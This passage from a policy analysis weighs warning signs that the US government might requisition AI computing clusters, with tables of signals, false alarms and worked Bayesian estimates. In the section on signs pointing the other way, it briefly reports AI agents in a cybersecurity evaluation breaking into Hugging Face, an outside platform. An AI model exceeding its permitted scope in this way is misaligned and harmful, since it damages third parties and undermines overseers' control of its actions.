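| Sign | Where it would appear | What could be mistaken for it | By December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed inventory of clusters | Commerce Department notices | Survey of another industry; plan for research computers | Not since the 2024 survey |
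| Finding that compute is scarce and critical | Federal Register | Title III determination; speech calling AI vital | No |
| Rule or delegation naming compute | Federal Register | Export rule on AI chips | No |
| DX rating for chips or computing time | Pentagon's list of DX programs; contract clauses | DX-rated missile program that needs chips | None known |
| Voluntary agreement among cloud companies | Federal Register; copy to Congress | Safety pledge by AI companies | No |
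| Set-aside or directive for compute | Federal Register; securities filings | Ordinary contract for reserved capacity | None known |
| Declared emergency naming AI | Federal Register; notice to Congress | Emergency over energy or foreign investment | None over American compute |
| Bill restoring requisition power | Bill texts; Congressional Record | Bill that only renews the Act | None known |
| Money set aside for compensation | Budget requests; spending bills; reports to Congress | Money to buy or rent chips | None known |
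| Government staff placed in data centers to run them | Contract clauses; securities filings; local news | Security inspectors; staff of a government customer | None known |

The later signs are mostly stronger evidence that a requisition is coming, but they leave less time before it happens. If government managers were running a data center, the requisition would probably have begun already. An inventory of computing power would come much earlier, but it has many other uses. The Commerce Department surveyed AI developers in 2024, and no known order for their compute followed.

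A scarcity finding falls somewhere in between. The March 2020 findings on medical supplies led to export limits rather than factory seizures, so a similar finding for chips would be a stronger sign of allocation than of requisition.

The wording of such a finding matters too. In the Act, Congress designated energy a "strategic and critical material" but added that this gave the president no new power to allocate fuel or electricity. A similar label for compute could get press coverage and change very little. A section 102 designation, which would ban the hoarding of AI chips, would be easier to spot, because the Act requires the president to publish it in the Federal Register but doesn't expressly require publication of the section 101(b) findings.

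The Pentagon approves DX ratings for programs, not for products. A contractor on a DX-rated missile program must pass the rating on when it orders chips, so some chip orders may already have one. Adding a military AI program to the DX list would be much more informative than a DX rating on a chip order.

A bill to restore the requisition power would probably be the warning sign that best combines strong evidence with early notice. Congress cannot pass an ordinary law in secret, and lawmakers would have few other reasons to propose this one. But many bills never get a vote, so support from the White House or a committee would be stronger evidence than the bill's introduction.

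### False alarms

Several announcements since 2023 could look like items in the table. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* describes a project to unify American AI infrastructure. Its stated purpose is to speed up scientific research, though it may sound like a register of every large cluster. The survey of 3D printing that Newsroom America reported in November is a better model for an inventory, since the government named the industry, the approximate number of companies and the purpose. A similar notice about cloud companies' chips would count as the first sign.

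In November 2026 the Commerce Department also released a rule about AI chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. The rule concerns export controls, which restrict where chips can go, and doesn't give the government priority over other customers. Readers can quickly tell the two kinds of rule apart because every rule in the Federal Register cites its legal authority. A new rule on priorities or allocations would cite the Defense Production Act and probably amend part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The main export control rules are in parts 730 to 774 of that title.

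A delegation would look much like the September order on energy. According to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, that order changed delegations from 2012 that Trump had already revised earlier in the year. A new paragraph giving the defense secretary authority over "computing resources" would be a real sign, even if it were only a few lines long.

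On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not a voluntary agreement under section 708, though it could be mistaken for one because it is voluntary and involves competitors. A section 708 agreement would require the attorney general's approval and public notice of the meetings, and it would probably cover shared capacity, not corporate governance.

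The government has also made declarations that sound like an AI emergency but concerned other matters. In June Trump made a finding about munitions, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". That phrase comes from section 708. The April determination on large-scale energy relied on the national energy emergency that Trump had declared in an earlier executive order. The closest case is from August 2023, when President Biden declared an emergency over American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology.

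*70% of Americans don't want data centers built nearby* (Collins, 2026) reports that authorities are using eminent domain to make landowners sell property for the infrastructure that data centers need. This helps the data centers' owners, so if anything it is mild evidence against a plan to seize their computers.

It also helps to search official documents for more than one name for AI. Trump has officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). An alert for "artificial intelligence" alone might miss an order that used the new term, or one that mentioned only "advanced computing" or "cloud services".

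### How much a sign should change an estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 2% chance that the government will requisition a large AI cluster in the next year. That would mean a requisition in 20 of 1,000 comparable years.

Suppose a sign appears in half of the years that end in a requisition but in only 5% of the others, making it ten times as likely before a requisition. It would appear in 10 of the 20 requisition years and 49 of the other 980. Of those 59 years, 10 end in a requisition, so a fairly strong sign should raise the observer's estimate from 2% to about 17%, which still leaves a requisition unlikely.

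If the sign is twice as likely before a requisition as in other years, it appears in 25% of those other years, or 245 of them. The estimate rises only to 10 in 255, or about 4%.

The same calculation is easier with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying the first number by 10 gives odds of 20 to 98, which is a chance of 20 ÷ 118, or about 17%.

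| How many times likelier the sign is before a requisition | Estimate after seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 (a routine rated order) | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 49 | 50% |

Nobody has good data for these ratios, since the US government has never requisitioned an AI cluster. A ratio of about two seems reasonable for an inventory, perhaps five for a scarcity finding, and ten or more for a requisition bill with White House support. Someone could reasonably double or halve any of these estimates.

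A second sign adds less evidence when it is closely linked to the first. A scarcity finding and a set-aside are linked because officials make the finding mainly in order to allocate. If the two signs were independent and each was ten times as likely before a requisition as otherwise, seeing both would raise the estimate to 67%. But suppose that once officials have made the finding, a set-aside follows 90% of the time if a requisition is coming and 60% of the time if it is not. The set-aside is then only 1.5 times as likely before a requisition, so it raises the estimate from 17% with the finding alone to 23%.

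The absence of a sign is also evidence against a requisition. In the first example, 10 of the 20 requisition years and 931 of the other years have no sign, so its absence lowers the estimate from 2% to about 1%. If the sign came before 90% of requisitions and appeared in 9% of other years, its absence would lower the estimate to about 0.2%. The lack of signs in early December 2026 is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the steps are hard to skip or hide.

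### Steps officials could skip or keep secret

Officials could skip most of the steps in the table. Existing delegations give Commerce authority over chips and computing time, so a new rule is optional. None of the main seizure laws requires an inventory, a voluntary agreement or a set-aside first. The government could also requisition a cluster without reserving money first, because the Judgment Fund pays court awards.

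If the government relies on the emergency economic powers law, it will find an emergency declaration harder to skip, because the president must publish one. But Title 10 requires only that war has begun or is imminent, and it does not require the president to announce that judgment in advance.

The government could take some steps in private. A federal paperwork law generally requires public notice before an agency asks ten or more companies the same questions. Commerce estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, so letters to only the nine largest might not require notice. A directive to a named company does not have to appear in the Federal Register, and the company's answers to a section 705 demand are normally confidential.

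Securities filings may not reveal a rated order. Listed companies must report important events, but an order for a tenth of the example cluster over 90 days is worth $54 million, a small sum for Amazon. A small cloud company with one site would be much more likely to report it. Companies also leave classified information out of their filings.

If cloud companies began adding lease terms that let them interrupt service for rated orders or government directives, it could be a sign that they expect such demands. Lawyers also add these clauses as a precaution, so one company's new terms would mean little, but the same change at several companies in one month would be worth investigating.

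Reports to Congress usually come too late to serve as a warning. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main job of the Act's interagency committee is now to report on Title I activity. H.R. 7688 would also require agencies to report their strategies for using the Act, but the reports would go to the committee and the fund's manager, and the public might not see them.

The administration has already kept important AI policy out of public view. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that by October 13, more than four months after Executive Order 14409, the administration had not published its framework for AI models. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. If officials can review frontier models on unpublished terms, they could probably also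 draft an allocation plan out of public view.

The Nvidia case was even less visible. Vice President Vance spoke privately with Huang and helped assure the directors that the administration did not consider him a national security threat. Only a few senior officials knew, according to a New York Times report cited by The Jerusalem Post. Cook quotes a Pentagon official who specifically denied that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg or Emil Michael had made such a proposal. Outsiders still cannot tell which account is right, so even a leak may not be clear evidence.

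If the Act expires on December 11, a lack of warning signs would be harder to interpret. New allocations and DX-rated contracts would no longer be among the possible signs, but the main seizure laws would remain in force.

### How short the warning could be

An executive order can be officially published days after the president signs it. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on June 5, three days after Trump signed it. The White House usually posts orders sooner than that, but it does not have to announce them in advance. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the signing of this order was a surprise and came more than a week after Trump had called off the release of another version.

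Rules can also appear quickly. Dille reported on the new chip rule four days after Huang resigned. Commerce may have started work earlier, but it issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments.

A new requisition law would probably give the longest public warning. The stopgap bill that extended the Act took a month to become law. Its draft text is dated August 2, the Senate passed it on August 8 by 90 votes to 6, the House passed it on September 1 by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it the next day. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) puts the extension in a single sentence between provisions on food aid and on fees for regulating toxic chemicals. But lawmakers could put a requisition power in a similar place, where someone would have to read the whole bill to find it.

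Section 18 has the longest built-in delay, because the congressional armed services committees must get 60 days' notice before a large order. The committees could keep the notice confidential, but a company that planned to refuse the order would have a strong reason to make it public.

In a war, or if the president considered war imminent, the government could place an order under Title 10, be refused and send in officials within a few days. Seizures in the Second World War came as little as a day after the last visible step. A president who cited no statute, as Truman did in 1952, could act within hours. Courts might later reverse the seizure, but an observer who waited for legal certainty would get no warning.

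An AI developer should therefore prepare before the strongest signs appear. Arranging backup capacity with a second cloud company or moving a training run would take weeks, and a developer that waited for a set-aside might find that the same order covered every large provider. This preparation would also help after a fire or a power failure, so it makes sense even at a 2% risk.

### Signs pointing the other way

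The response to a serious 2026 incident suggests that officials turn first to ordinary law. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

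California's lawsuit is weak evidence of what a president would do, because the state has no authority under the Defense Production Act. The subpoenas are somewhat stronger evidence because they are federal, though the commission might have investigated even if the Pentagon had wanted OpenAI's chips. In the four months after the break-in, no official is known to have tried to take control of the computers involved, which is stronger evidence than the lawsuit or the subpoenas.

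If that is half as likely when a requisition is coming as when one is not, it lowers a 2% estimate of the chance of requisition to about 1%. It is also evidence about only one motive, since a government that does not seize compute after an accident might still do so to win a war.

The administration has also said that it prefers cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

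These statements deserve some weight but not much. The same administration gave Anthropic a three-day ultimatum in February, and Conner calls the review of new models a de facto licensing system. Cooperation can also come before government control, as it did with the railroads in 1917.

The government's spending is harder to dismiss, especially the $9 billion for intelligence agencies' AI chips. A requisition would save little money, because the government would still owe the owner roughly the market rent. Its main advantage is access to machines that nobody will rent out. If agencies keep signing ordinary leases, or if new data centers leave cloud companies with unused chips, officials will have less reason to requisition any.
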